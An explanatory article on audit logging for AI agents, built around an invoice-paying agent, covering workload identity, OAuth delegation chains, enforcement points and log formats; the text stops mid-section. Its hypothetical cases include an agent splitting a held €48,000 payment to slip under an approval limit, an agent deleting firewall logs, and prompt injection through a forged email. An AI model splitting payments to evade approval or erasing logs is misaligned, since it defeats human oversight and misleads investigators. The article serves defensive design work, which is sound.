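# Audit logs for AI agents: recording identity, decisions and downgrades, and proving them after an incident

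## What an agent audit log is and what it must prove

An agent audit log is a chronological record of what an AI agent did, on whose authority and under which rules. Organisations keep one so that people who were not present can check the agent's actions later. Audit logs predate AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as any chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. NIST's definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, requiring enough detail to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result. Agents need the stricter standard because they reach a result through many small steps, and the harm often lies in the sequence.

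### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a bicycle maker sends its incoming invoices to an accounting firm, which runs an AI agent that pays them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, updated 5 June 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Such an agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces output. When an invoice from a tyre supplier arrives, the model reads it and outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to use the payment tool with a certain amount, account number and invoice number.

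The agent runtime is the software around the model. It receives the model's request, holds the credentials for the bank, passes the payment on and returns the bank's answer to the model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this layer the harness and stresses that the model only proposes an action, while the harness determines whether and how the proposal changes anything outside. A copy of the model's output is therefore evidence of a request, and only records from the runtime and the bank can establish whether money moved.

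The accounting firm may also use a supervising agent that calls one sub-agent to read the email and another to match the invoice to a purchase order. Some systems create sub-agents on their own while they run, and operators cannot always see them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together.

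The enforcement point sits between the tool call and the bank, and holds each action back until the firm's rules produce a policy decision: allow, deny or escalate to a human. Here one rule sends every payment above €10,000 to a member of staff. Checking each call in software takes so little time that speed is a poor reason to leave calls unchecked. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that Aegis, an enforcement point they built, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but the test is too small to show much about how it would perform against real attackers.

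### How an audit log differs from traces and monitoring

A developer who wants to know why the agent misread an invoice opens a debugging trace, which is a detailed record of prompts, outputs and errors. She can trust it because her own team made it and nobody gains by falsifying it. Operations staff monitor performance using measures such as response times, error rates and the cost per invoice, and a sample of the calls is often enough for them.

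An audit log has to satisfy a reader who may be an opponent. A log that keeps only a sample of events may omit the payment in dispute, and running the agent again will not recover it, since the same prompt can lead to different actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) traces the difference between audit logs and ordinary monitoring to trust. Ordinary monitoring tools are built for editable logs that a single party both writes and reads, and such logs can't be trusted once the operator has a reason to alter them.

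The format of the records also affects how precisely they can be searched. In the same team's tests, queries over structured records of rule checks and delegations returned only relevant results. With plain text search, about one hit in 77 was relevant for rule checks (a precision of 0.013) and one in 13 for delegations (0.077). The workloads were synthetic, so the size of the gap may differ in a real firm's logs.

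### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even excellent auditors may be unable to tell the accounting firm what happened if its runtime never recorded the evidence they need.

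The paper concludes from these definitions that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That is true of accountability in this sense. A contract could still require the accounting firm to refund every wrong payment, whatever the cause, and the bicycle maker would get its money back without anyone knowing what went wrong. But the contract would not show the firm which part to repair, or whether it has a claim against the company that sold it the software.

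Shi and DiFranzo treat accountability as a procedure in which someone must answer to a forum that can question, judge and require correction. Even a good log is only evidence in that procedure, so it does not produce accountability by itself. The two researchers examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, means of recovery in 2 and a way for people to contest an action in 1. These counts may understate what exists, because they chose the documents for their technical detail and companies may have unpublished procedures.

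### The five questions

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). An auditor therefore has to establish the action (s), its context (c), the verdict under a stated policy (ν, comply or violate), the responsible component or chain (r), and how the supporting record was protected (σ), and so whether the evidence is trustworthy. Suppose the bicycle maker discovers that €48,000 meant for the tyre supplier has gone to a stranger's account.

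**What happened?** The log holds five entries that read "payment tool called, success", with no amounts or account numbers. They don't show whether the agent sent a wrong account number or the bank misdirected a correct one. The paper distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the record at all, from fidelity, whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. This log has full coverage of the payments, but its fidelity is too low to be of much use.

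An audit log must record the context of each action. With their details included, the entries show five payments of €9,600, each under the €10,000 limit and apparently routine. But the agent had first requested a single payment of €48,000, and split the sum after the enforcement point held that request for approval. If the log records only successful calls, it omits the held request, and an investigator can't tell whether the supplier bills in instalments or the agent worked around a control. This kind of loss is common because current tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as distinct phases.

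**Did it comply?** Another of the firm's rules requires an employee to telephone the supplier before the first payment to a new bank account. If the log format has no field for the call, the answer is a third outcome besides "comply" and "violate", which the paper marks ⊥, undecidable. The paper proves that when a policy requires a field that none of the relevant records contains, the log cannot show whether the policy was followed, however many events it holds. The firm therefore has to go through its rules before it designs its records.

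The proposition covers structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields. "Do not split an invoice to avoid approval" becomes structural once every payment record includes an invoice number, because a program can then add up the payments for each invoice. "Pay only invoices that look genuine" is not structural, because checking it requires judgement.

**Who was responsible?** The payment agent made the five calls, but the new account number came from the sub-agent that reads email, which had taken it from a forged message. A log that names only the payment agent doesn't show the sub-agent's part in the error. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a similar case, in which planning, retrieval and execution agents share the approval of a payment and fragmented logs obscure which of them caused the error. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool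 and uses a procurement agent's broad privileges to approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions.

Even Aegis captured only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation behind them. Many organisations cannot identify even the executor. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys (passwords for programs). A workload identity would instead give each running piece of software its own cryptographic key.

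**Is the evidence trustworthy?** Suppose the log is complete and includes an entry in which the bicycle maker's finance director approves the new account. If a database administrator at the accounting firm could have inserted that entry last week, the answers to the other four questions are unreliable too. Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale from none, through append-only storage and hash chaining, to digital signatures. Only two of the existing approaches they compared had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

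An agent can be a threat to its own log. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical insider who asks a software-patching agent to also "clean up the firewall logs", which the agent deletes because its permissions allow it. The guidance therefore recommends isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs.

The paper does not formally prove that five questions are enough, and it does not yet include a complete audit of a deployed system. It also leaves open how much coverage or fidelity is sufficient, which will depend on the risks of each deployment. The questions already work for finding gaps, because each can fail while the other four appear to have good answers.

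### Who may dispute the log

The accounting firm operates the agent and usually holds the log, so it is the best-informed party but also the least neutral. It may want to hide that its staff had switched off the telephone rule to clear a backlog, or deny that anyone saw the held payment. The software supplier that sold the runtime would rather blame the firm's settings than a defect in its own product. If the supplier also hosts the service, it holds part of the record.

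The bicycle maker, as the customer, may deny that its finance director approved the new account, or claim that it never authorised the agent to pay in instalments. The tyre supplier still hasn't been paid and can't see any of the records. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an affected outsider like this may need only a narrow extract: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to seek a correction. Auditors need much more, including the permissions and the version of the policy in force at the time.

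A regulator will ask whether the controls the firm described were working on the day of the incident. It has less to hide than the companies, though a regulator that received an early warning and did nothing may dispute what the warning contained. A court has no position to defend, but it has to rely on explanations of the log from people who all have a stake in them.

In one scenario from Bindschaedler and colleagues, one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, the action causes harm, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone authorised it. A neutral third party must then be able to verify the record without trusting either operator.

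### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

This kind of verification relies on standard cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns data of practically any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry compares the digest to a fingerprint and says that, with an approved function, it is infeasible to find either an input that produces a digest chosen in advance or two different inputs with the same digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is one payment record or a year of them. Changing €9,600 to €9,500 in a record produces a completely different digest.

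A digest protects a log only when a copy of the digest is out of reach of anyone who might change the log. If the accounting firm holds the only copy of yesterday's digest, it can alter yesterday's records and compute a new one. It can't alter them unnoticed if the bicycle maker also has a copy.

A key pair is two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a record, the recorder (the component that writes the log) typically hashes the record and applies the private key to the digest, which produces a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from this exact record with the matching private key. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists proof of origin, integrity and non-repudiation as services of a signature, but not confidentiality. Anyone who obtains a signed record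 can read it unless the firm also encrypts it.

As NIST defines it, non-repudiation lets a third party verify that data came from the holder of a particular private key. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that a signer cannot credibly deny a valid signature because only the signer knows the private key. Certificate authorities issue signed certificates that bind a public key to an identity. A shared password cannot prove who sent a message, because anyone who knows the password could have sent it.

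All of this assumes that the signer alone controls the key and signs true statements. An intruder who copies the accounting firm's private key can sign as the firm, and the firm can sign a false entry itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit for their own recorder. Their system cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker fully controls the machine, and it never guarantees that every event reaches the recorder. A valid signature on the finance director's approval therefore proves that someone with the key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. Proof that the director approved anything depends on the software that wrote the entry and on evidence from outside the log, such as the director's own signature. Remote attestation can identify that software by having the machine prove what it is running.

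## Recording which agent acted and on whose authority

An audit record can attribute a payment to one agent only if that agent had its own credential when it paid. The accounting firm can't add this distinction after the incident, because a bank that received the same login from every program can't tell the programs apart.

### How shared credentials destroy attribution

Many companies give their software a service account, a login meant for programs instead of people. Suppose the payment agent, a nightly bookkeeping script and two developers all use the account "svc-payments". If the bank's log lists five payments by svc-payments, any of the four could have made each one.

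A static API key, like a shared password, doesn't show who used it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an antipattern for agent identity. Static keys also tend to stay valid for a long time because replacing them is awkward. An intruder who copied a key from an error message in March can use it to make payments in June, and the records will look like the agent's own.

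When an agent uses a person's token, the log records a false name rather than a vague one. If the agent works inside the login session of the bicycle maker's finance director, the log attributes the five payments to her. She never saw them, but she can't prove that from the records.

Sub-agents can recreate the problem within a single system. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. Every request then appears to come from the first agent, according to the meeting notes. Agents can share even a credential that requires proof of holding a private key if they run in the same process, where each has access to the key.

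### Issuing a workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open specifications for giving each program its own identity, and SPIRE is software that implements them. A SPIFFE identifier for the payment agent might be `spiffe://accounts.example/agent/payment`. Here `accounts.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems under the same security rules, and `/agent/payment` identifies the program.

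SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how a program gets its identity. SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs credentials, and a small helper program on every machine. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it involves no AI.

An administrator first registers the payment agent. The registration entry links the agent's identifier to properties that the running program must have, such as the user account it runs under or its location on disk.

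The server then checks the machine. On Amazon's cloud, the helper obtains an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the server, which asks Amazon to confirm it. For a machine in the firm's own office, the proof can be a private key in a security chip or a single-use token that an administrator supplies at installation. Once the machine passes the check, the server issues a credential to the helper itself and sends it the registration entries for that machine. The helper requests a certificate for each entry and keeps them ready.

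The payment agent's runtime then requests its identity from the helper over a local connection, without presenting a password. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the process's properties. These can include the digest of the container image (the packaged program) and a hash of the program file, according to a guide by Evertrust. If the properties match a registration entry, the helper hands over the certificate.

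The finished credential consists of a signed certificate, which contains the identifier and a public key, and the matching private key. When the runtime connects to another service, it proves that it holds the private key without sending it. A thief who copies only the certificate therefore can't impersonate the runtime, whereas a copied API key works immediately. According to *Identity & SPIFFE*, the certificate expires after one hour by default, and the helper obtains a new one before then. If someone steals the private key but can't get back into the machine, investigators have only a short period of suspect records to examine.

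How much the name proves depends on the properties the administrator registered. If the entry requires only a certain user account, any program running under that account can obtain the payment agent's identity. If it requires an image digest, the name identifies one exact build. In both cases the operating system reports these properties, so an intruder who controls it can falsify them. Hardware attestation addresses this weakness. SPIRE also cannot distinguish between two agents inside one process, so the firm has to run its email sub-agent as a separate process to give it its own identity.

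### WIMSE and the IETF draft on AI agents

Companies often combine SPIFFE with other identity standards in incompatible ways. The IETF set up the Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group to address this problem. According to its charter, in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, it remains unclear how to combine SPIFFE, the authorisation framework OAuth and the token format JWT.

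*Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026; version -08, 6 July 2026) generalises SPIFFE in two ways. It accepts any identifier that names a workload within a trust domain, including SPIFFE identifiers, and it binds keys to signed tokens as well as to certificates. Tokens help because an encrypted connection often ends at a gateway, which opens a second connection to the service behind it. On that second connection, the certificate identifies the gateway, not the agent. With a WIMSE token, the agent can sign a short-lived proof for each request, and the service can check it regardless of how many gateways the request passes through.

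All seven of the group's documents were still drafts in July 2026. IETF slides from that month show that the one on credentials was in its last call for comments.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies this work to AI agents without proposing a new protocol. Its six authors come from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and tools, so that existing identity standards apply to it. At the July meeting most speakers supported the draft, but one objected that it conflated definitions. Another said that not every agent is a workload, and asked whether a program with only a client name and a secret would count as one.

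The working group adopted draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced it in September 2026, according to the IETF's page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The last version under the old name is -03, dated 6 July 2026. The group has taken over the work and may still change the text a good deal, so anyone who designs a log from version -03 should compare that version with its successor. The draft uses "must" throughout, but its intended status is informational, so its rules are not binding.

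Yaron Sheffer, who co-writes another WIMSE draft, criticised this mismatch in a June 2026 review, which *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026) quotes in full. Sheffer also asked when an agent needs OAuth at all, and suggested that a workload identity could be enough for a call within one trust domain and without delegation.

### Carrying authority from a person to a sub-agent

A workload identity establishes only which program acted. OAuth adds whether anyone gave it permission. The finance director logs in to the accounting firm's authorisation server and approves limited access for the payment agent, so the agent never needs her password. The agent then identifies itself to the server with its own credential and receives an access token. The token names the finance director in its "sub" field and the agent in its "client_id" field.

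Suppose the payment agent now has the email sub-agent search the mailbox for the tyre supplier's invoice. OAuth's token exchange, a standard known as RFC 8693, takes one token for the person acted for and another for the program that will act. The authorisation server checks both and issues a new token with an "act" (actor) field. When authority has passed through several programs, the fields nest:

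```json
{
  "sub": "finance-director",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://accounts.example/agent/email-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://accounts.example/agent/payment"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the current actor, the email sub-agent, and the inner one names the payment agent that delegated to it. Under the standard, a service may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding on access. Earlier actors are "informational only".

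The inner names are essential for an audit, though a developer might conclude from this rule that they are safe to drop. Without the payment agent's name, the finance director would appear to have instructed the email sub-agent herself. Investigators couldn't see which agent had passed on her authority, or check what else that agent had delegated.

A firm may have good reason to hide some names from outsiders, because a full chain exposes its staff and internal systems. It can send the outside service a shortened chain and keep the complete one in its own log. It should mark the omission, since an unmarked gap looks the same as tampering.

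Even a complete delegation chain can be false, because RFC 8693 doesn't require a signature on each step. The token's signature proves only that the server issued it. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 note with no named author, argues that a dishonest intermediary could obtain a valid token describing a delegation that never happened. The note reports no attack on a real system, but the gap it describes follows from the standard's text. It recommends that the operator keep a separate record of every delegation and compare incoming chains with it.

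Two individual drafts propose changes to the tokens themselves. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, version -01, 15 June 2026) defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the actor chain they disclose and whether recipients can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, version -00, 30 April 2026) proposes one structure for the actor field across several kinds of token.

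The firm's payment tool may consist of several small programs. If they pass an access token between them, it could leak and let a thief start a different payment. The tool can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token, which fixes details such as the amount and carries a unique transaction identifier. If every program logs that identifier, investigators can gather all the entries for one payment.

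### The identity fields and what they settle

The table shows the identity part of one audit record, which the recorder wrote when the email sub-agent opened the forged message. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value in this record | What it later settles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | `spiffe://accounts.example/agent/email-reader` | Which agent acted, across restarts and new certificates |
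| Instance | Run 0412, process 2 | Which of several simultaneous copies acted |
| Credential fingerprint | SHA-256 digest beginning 9c41 | Which records are in doubt if someone steals a key |
| Issuer and expiry | accounts.example; 12 November 2026, 10:02 UTC | Who vouched for the name, and whether the credential was still valid |
| Checks passed at issue | Cloud identity document, user account, image digest | How much the name proves about the software |
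| Model and version | mail-model 2.3 | Whether a change of model came before the error |
| Configuration digest | SHA-256 digest beginning 5be0 | Whether the agent ran with the approved prompt, tools and settings |
| Accountable owner | Head of accounts payable, accounting firm | Who must answer for the agent |
| Person acted for | Finance director, bicycle maker | Whose authority the agent used |
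| Delegation chain | Finance director → payment agent (run 0412, process 1) → email sub-agent | Who passed the authority on |
| Transaction identifier | tx-5519 | Which other records belong to the same job |

The payment agent's own records have the same transaction identifier but a shorter delegation chain, which lists only the finance director and the payment agent. The email sub-agent supplied the stranger's account number, but it isn't in this chain because it received its authority from the payment agent. A delegation chain traces authority and not data, so investigators need the transaction identifier to connect the payments with the forged email.

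Some of these fields have little to do with conventional identity systems. The minimum list of audit events in version -03 covers the agent's identifier, the person it acted for and the state of the checks, but not the model, the configuration or the owner. Yet an employee can rewrite the agent's instructions, which may change its behaviour completely, without changing its certificate.

The configuration digest records that the agent's configuration changed, but it is useful only if the firm also keeps the old configuration files, because nobody can recover a prompt from its digest. The model version is usually reported by the model provider, and the firm cannot check it. A job title with a dated list of the people who held it will identify the agent's owner for longer than a personal name will.

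The log should contain a digest or identifier of each token, never the token itself. Otherwise, anyone who can read the log could use a token that is still valid.

### One identity per agent type or per run

The accounting firm might run 20 copies of its payment agent at the end of the month. It could give them all the same identifier, which keeps the access rules simple and the agent's history in one place. It could instead create a new identifier for each run. That separates the copies, but the firm would accumulate thousands of identifiers and need some other way to recognise that the agent at fault in May was the same one as in April.

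Salowey and colleagues permit both arrangements and require recipients to interpret an identifier as the issuing trust domain defines it. Kasselman and colleagues call for exactly one identifier per agent, unchanged for as long as that identity exists. An audit log usually works best with a stable identifier for the agent type and a separate instance field.

The log needs an instance field as well as the credential fingerprint, because SPIRE's helper stores one certificate per registration entry. Two copies on the same machine that match the same entry therefore receive the same certificate. The instance number has to come from the runtime, and SPIRE doesn't verify it.

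### Credentials within the model's reach

Some developers put an API key in the model's prompt so that the model can include it in its tool calls. An attacker can steal the key by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads. The forged invoice email, for example, could contain an instruction to repeat any keys the model has been given.

Version -03 forbids giving the model access to any credentials, as Sheffer had requested a month earlier. Bu suggests a design in which a separate component holds the keys, receives limited requests from the model and can refuse them. Even if an attacker manipulates the model through an email, the resulting request still has to pass that component's rules.

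The separation also protects the log's value as evidence. If the model could read a key, any of its outputs might have disclosed it, and investigators would have to doubt every record made with that key since the first possible leak.

### Agents that outlive their credentials

An agent that works through a backlog for nine hours will use several one-hour certificates, each with a different fingerprint. The recorder should therefore log the old and new fingerprints at every renewal. It should also log failed renewals, because an agent that carries on with an expired certificate has weaker proof of identity.

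The identifier, however, has to last longer than the agent. If the accounting firm retires its payment agent in December and gives the name to a new one in January, a search for that name will return the records of both. In the review, Sheffer pointed out that the draft did not cover retiring agents, and asked how long an identifier should remain available for investigations and in what register. Version -03 still describes only how a credential is first issued and renewed. Until the group settles the matter, a firm can make sure it never reuses a name, and keep each retired agent's entry and certificates for as long as it keeps the records.

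### Chains that stop at a company boundary

Suppose the payment agent asks an outside company to confirm that the new bank account belongs to the tyre supplier. That company's agent passes the question to a data vendor's agent, which wrongly answers yes. The accounting firm's log ends with its request, and the vendor's log may begin with the outside company, so neither contains the whole chain from the finance director to the vendor.

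OAuth lets the payment agent cross the boundary by exchanging its token for a signed grant. The agent presents the grant to the other company's authorisation server, which issues a token for its own domain. But Kasselman and colleagues also require that such exchanges disclose only what the authorisation decision needs, so the receiving company may never learn the earlier names. Transaction tokens don't solve this problem because they currently work only within a single trust domain.

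If both companies record a digest of the signed grant, an investigator who obtains the two logs can still match the entries while each company keeps its internal names private. This works only if both retain their records long enough, which a contract can require.

Agents rented from a vendor are harder to identify. Sheffer noted that a company using one may be unable to check its software, issue credentials to it or control when it is retired. The company's log can then show only which vendor's service it called.

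*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, version -01, July 2026) addresses delegation between separately run organisations. Other proposals compete with it, and people were still announcing new drafts on delegation between agents in September (IETF mailing-list index, 2026). For now, a firm that needs cross-company records has to agree on a format with its partners.

### What identity cannot show

Identity records cannot show why the model chose an action. The payment agent would have the same certificate, owner and delegation chain whether it split the €48,000 for a legitimate reason or to avoid approval. A forged email can also change the model's behaviour without changing the agent's identity.

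Sheffer makes a similar point about human confirmation. Ordinary login security aims to stop outsiders from posing as the user, but with agents the main worry is that the genuine agent will exceed its authority. Better credentials can't prevent or reveal that, so investigators have to compare the authority the agent held with what it requested and did.

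## Recording what was requested, decided and done

Investigators need the request, the decision and the result recorded separately so that they can compare what an agent was authorised to do with what it did. An entry that reads "payment approved and sent" merges all three, so investigators cannot tell whether the approval came before the payment.

### Minimum contents in four specifications

Version -03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires audit events to record at least seven items:

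1. the agent's authenticated identifier
2. the user or system it acts for, if there is one
3. the resource or tool
4. the requested action and the authorization decision
5. the time and an identifier that links the records of one request
6. the result of security checks, or the risk level, that influenced the decision
7. any revocation or other corrective step, with its cause

The list stops at the decision, so a firm could record all seven items and still not know from its log whether the bank carried out an allowed payment. The list also omits the rule version, although the draft elsewhere expects policies to have versions.

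Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (version -01, 7 September 2026), sort events into four types of record. One of their examples is a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To find out which agent was at fault, she needs all four types:

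- Interaction records contain prompts, model responses, instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Action records contain calls to tools and services, captured at the boundary where they took effect.
- Delegation records contain each transfer of authority, with its scope and limits.
- Authorization transition records contain changes in what the agent may do, such as an approval that widens its permissions.

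A shared trace identifier connects the records, and each record also points to the event before it. The field names are still placeholders. The main candidate format for recording conversations between users and agents is IETF's *Verifiable ACRs*, a draft from February 2026.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, version -01, 19 August 2026) specifies a more complete format with 12 mandatory fields. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026 as an individual draft, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* (1.0-DRAFT, as of June 2026) covers logging in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against policies.

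| What the log should settle | Kasselman and colleagues: minimum events | Kühlewind and Birkholz: record types | Sharif: mandatory fields | Microsoft: required fields and decision outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Authenticated identifier | Actor or delegator in each record | `agent_id`, `agent_version` | `agent_id` |
| For whom | User or system acted for | Delegation record | None | None |
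| What it requested | Resource or tool, action | Interaction and action records | `action_type`, `action_detail` | `event_type`, `action` |
| The decision | Authorization decision | Interaction record (approval or refusal) | `outcome`: success, denied, escalated | `decision`: allow, deny, escalate, warn |
| The result | None | Separate records from the service | `outcome`: success, failure, timeout | None |
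| When | Timestamp | Timestamp | `timestamp`, `record_phase` | `timestamp` |
| Which records belong together | Correlation identifier | Trace and parent identifiers | `record_id`, `session_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | None |
| State of the checks | Security checks or risk level | Optional attestation | `trust_level` | None |
| Changes in permission | Revocation or correction, with cause | Authorization transition record | A lifecycle record | None |

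Decision outcomes don't map directly from one format to another. Microsoft's "warn" lets the action proceed and flags it for review, so investigators should count it as an allow. In Sharif's format, a "success" recorded before execution means that the enforcement point permitted the action, while one recorded afterwards means that the action worked. Anyone who searches for successful payments without checking `record_phase` may count permissions as completed payments.

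Microsoft also defines a more detailed entry with an optional result field, which defaults to "success". If a developer forgets to fill it in, a failed payment will look like a successful one, so "unknown" would be a safer default.

### One payment from request to result

At 09:40 on 12 November, the payment agent receives an invoice for €14,200 from the bicycle maker's frame supplier. The model outputs a call to the payment tool with the amount, the account number and the invoice number. The enforcement point holds the call, and the recorder logs the request exactly as the model made it.

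The enforcement point then collects the policy inputs, which are the facts the firm's rules depend on. Here they include the amount, the date of the first payment to this account and the sum already paid on the invoice. The log has to preserve these values because the supplier register may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It also has to record the version of the rules. If the firm raises its approval limit from €10,000 to €20,000 in December, an investigator can see from the version number that the lower limit applied in November.

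Revision 7 of the rules produces the decision "escalate". At 09:52 the head of accounts payable sees the amount, account and invoice on her own screen and approves the payment. The recorder logs her identity, the details she saw and her answer. The enforcement point now allows the call, and the recorder writes that decision before the call goes to the bank.

When the bank answers, the recorder adds the result and the bank's reference number. An "accepted" result may mean only that the bank has queued the payment, so a later rejection needs its own record.

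### Records before and after execution

The last decision and the result could look like this in Sharif's format. The example shortens the identifiers and digests and leaves out six of the 12 mandatory fields.

```json
[
  {
    "record_id": "rec-0871",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:52:10Z",
    "action_type": "decision",
    "record_phase": "pre_execution",
    "outcome": "success",
    "action_detail": {
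      "decision_type": "approve",
      "policy_ref": "payment-rules-7",
      "approval_record_id": "rec-0870",
      "parameters_hash": "4be1..."
    }
  },
  {
    "record_id": "rec-0872",
    "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:52:12Z",
    "action_type": "tool_call",
    "record_phase": "post_execution",
    "outcome": "success",
    "action_detail": {
      "tool_name": "bank_payment",
      "authorization_record_id": "rec-0871",
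      "parameters_hash": "4be1..."
    }
  }
]
```

The `authorization_record_id` in the payment record points back to the decision. The decision record also includes the approval's identifier and a digest of the payment details, two fields that Sharif doesn't list for decisions. The digest links the decision to this amount and this account. Without it, the agent could get approval for the frame maker's invoice and then make a different payment under the same approval.

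Suppose the firm kept only the payment record, with an added note that the limit check had passed. The recorder could write the same note whether the payment waited for the check, the check ran while the bank was already paying, or the check ran an hour later. The entry therefore can't prove that the payment waited for the check. Sharif's first version had this gap, so a log written entirely after the fact could conform to that version.

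Version -01 requires a pre-execution record for every decision that denies or escalates an action. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one before any action that moves money, changes external data or delegates to another agent. An invoice agent may fall outside that class, in which case the firm could record its allowed payments only afterwards. This would save very little time or storage, since Sharif estimates that a signed record takes about 2 milliseconds and at most 2 kilobytes.

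The `record_phase` label doesn't itself prove when the recorder wrote an entry. The draft's worked example, a £500 transfer, includes a sanctions check marked "pre_execution" that also gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check finished. Sharif's validation rules wouldn't catch this, because they compare the label with the type of action, not with the real order of events.

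Proof that the decision came before the payment has to come from someone outside the recorder's control. The bank could refuse any payment that arrives without a signed decision, or an independent timestamping service could sign the decision's digest before the payment. Sharif estimates that such a timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a payment but slow for every email the agent opens.

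Even a well-dated denial doesn't prove that the payment didn't go through, because the agent may have reached the bank by another route. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) explicitly excludes this case. Its enforcement point, Aegis, doesn't detect calls that bypass the software library it monitors. Investigators therefore have to check the bank's records too.

Microsoft prioritizes keeping the agent running. Its specification forbids logging from delaying a decision, and events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, the software discards the oldest event and keeps a count of those lost. A payment could therefore go through while its record is still waiting, and the record might never reach storage. That risk is reasonable when the agent reads an email, but for payments the accounting firm would do better to stop the agent until the record can be written.

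### Denials, retries and approvals

A denial needs a reason that a program can read. Sharif defines nine codes, including one for a missing permission and one for a match on a sanctions list, and firms can add their own. With a code for exceeding the €10,000 limit, the accounting firm could count how often the limit blocked its agent's requests.

Retries are easier to leave out of a log. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent looks up customer records and drafts an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the email and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the lookup and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the first draft got through or the agent rephrased it until it did.

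The paper measures such gaps by the share of a run's phases that the log covers and by the total length of the missing phases. Both measures are necessary, because a log that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand. Neither can distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Marking the start and end of every phase would help, because an approval request with no closing entry would then show that something is missing.

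None of the four specifications has a mandatory field that marks an action as a retry. Such a field would be hard to fill in automatically, because the five payments of €9,600 looked different from the €48,000 request that the enforcement point had held. The invoice number connects them, so the log should record it for denied and held requests as well as for completed payments.

It can be unclear whether a person really gave an approval. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not enough to authorise an action. The agent must use it to obtain a grant from the authorization server, for example through a message to the approver's phone. Otherwise an intruder who controls the agent runtime could report a click that nobody made. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that CIBA, the protocol they propose, works less well when the need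 for confirmation arises in the middle of a task.

The log should also distinguish requests that a reviewer refused from requests that no one answered, because only a refusal shows that someone considered the payment. Aegis pauses the agent and checks for a reviewer's answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want records of actions that should have been escalated to a human but were not. An enforcement point can hardly write such a record at the time, because it would have escalated the action if it had detected the need to. The record has to come from a later check of the log against the rules, which works only if the log contains the fields needed to apply the rules.

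### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the firm forbids employees from approving payments to supplier bank accounts they registered. The log holds 4,000 approvals, each with a time, an amount and the word "approved", but it doesn't record who approved them. Nobody can tell from this log whether anyone broke the rule, and another 4,000 entries of the same kind would not help.

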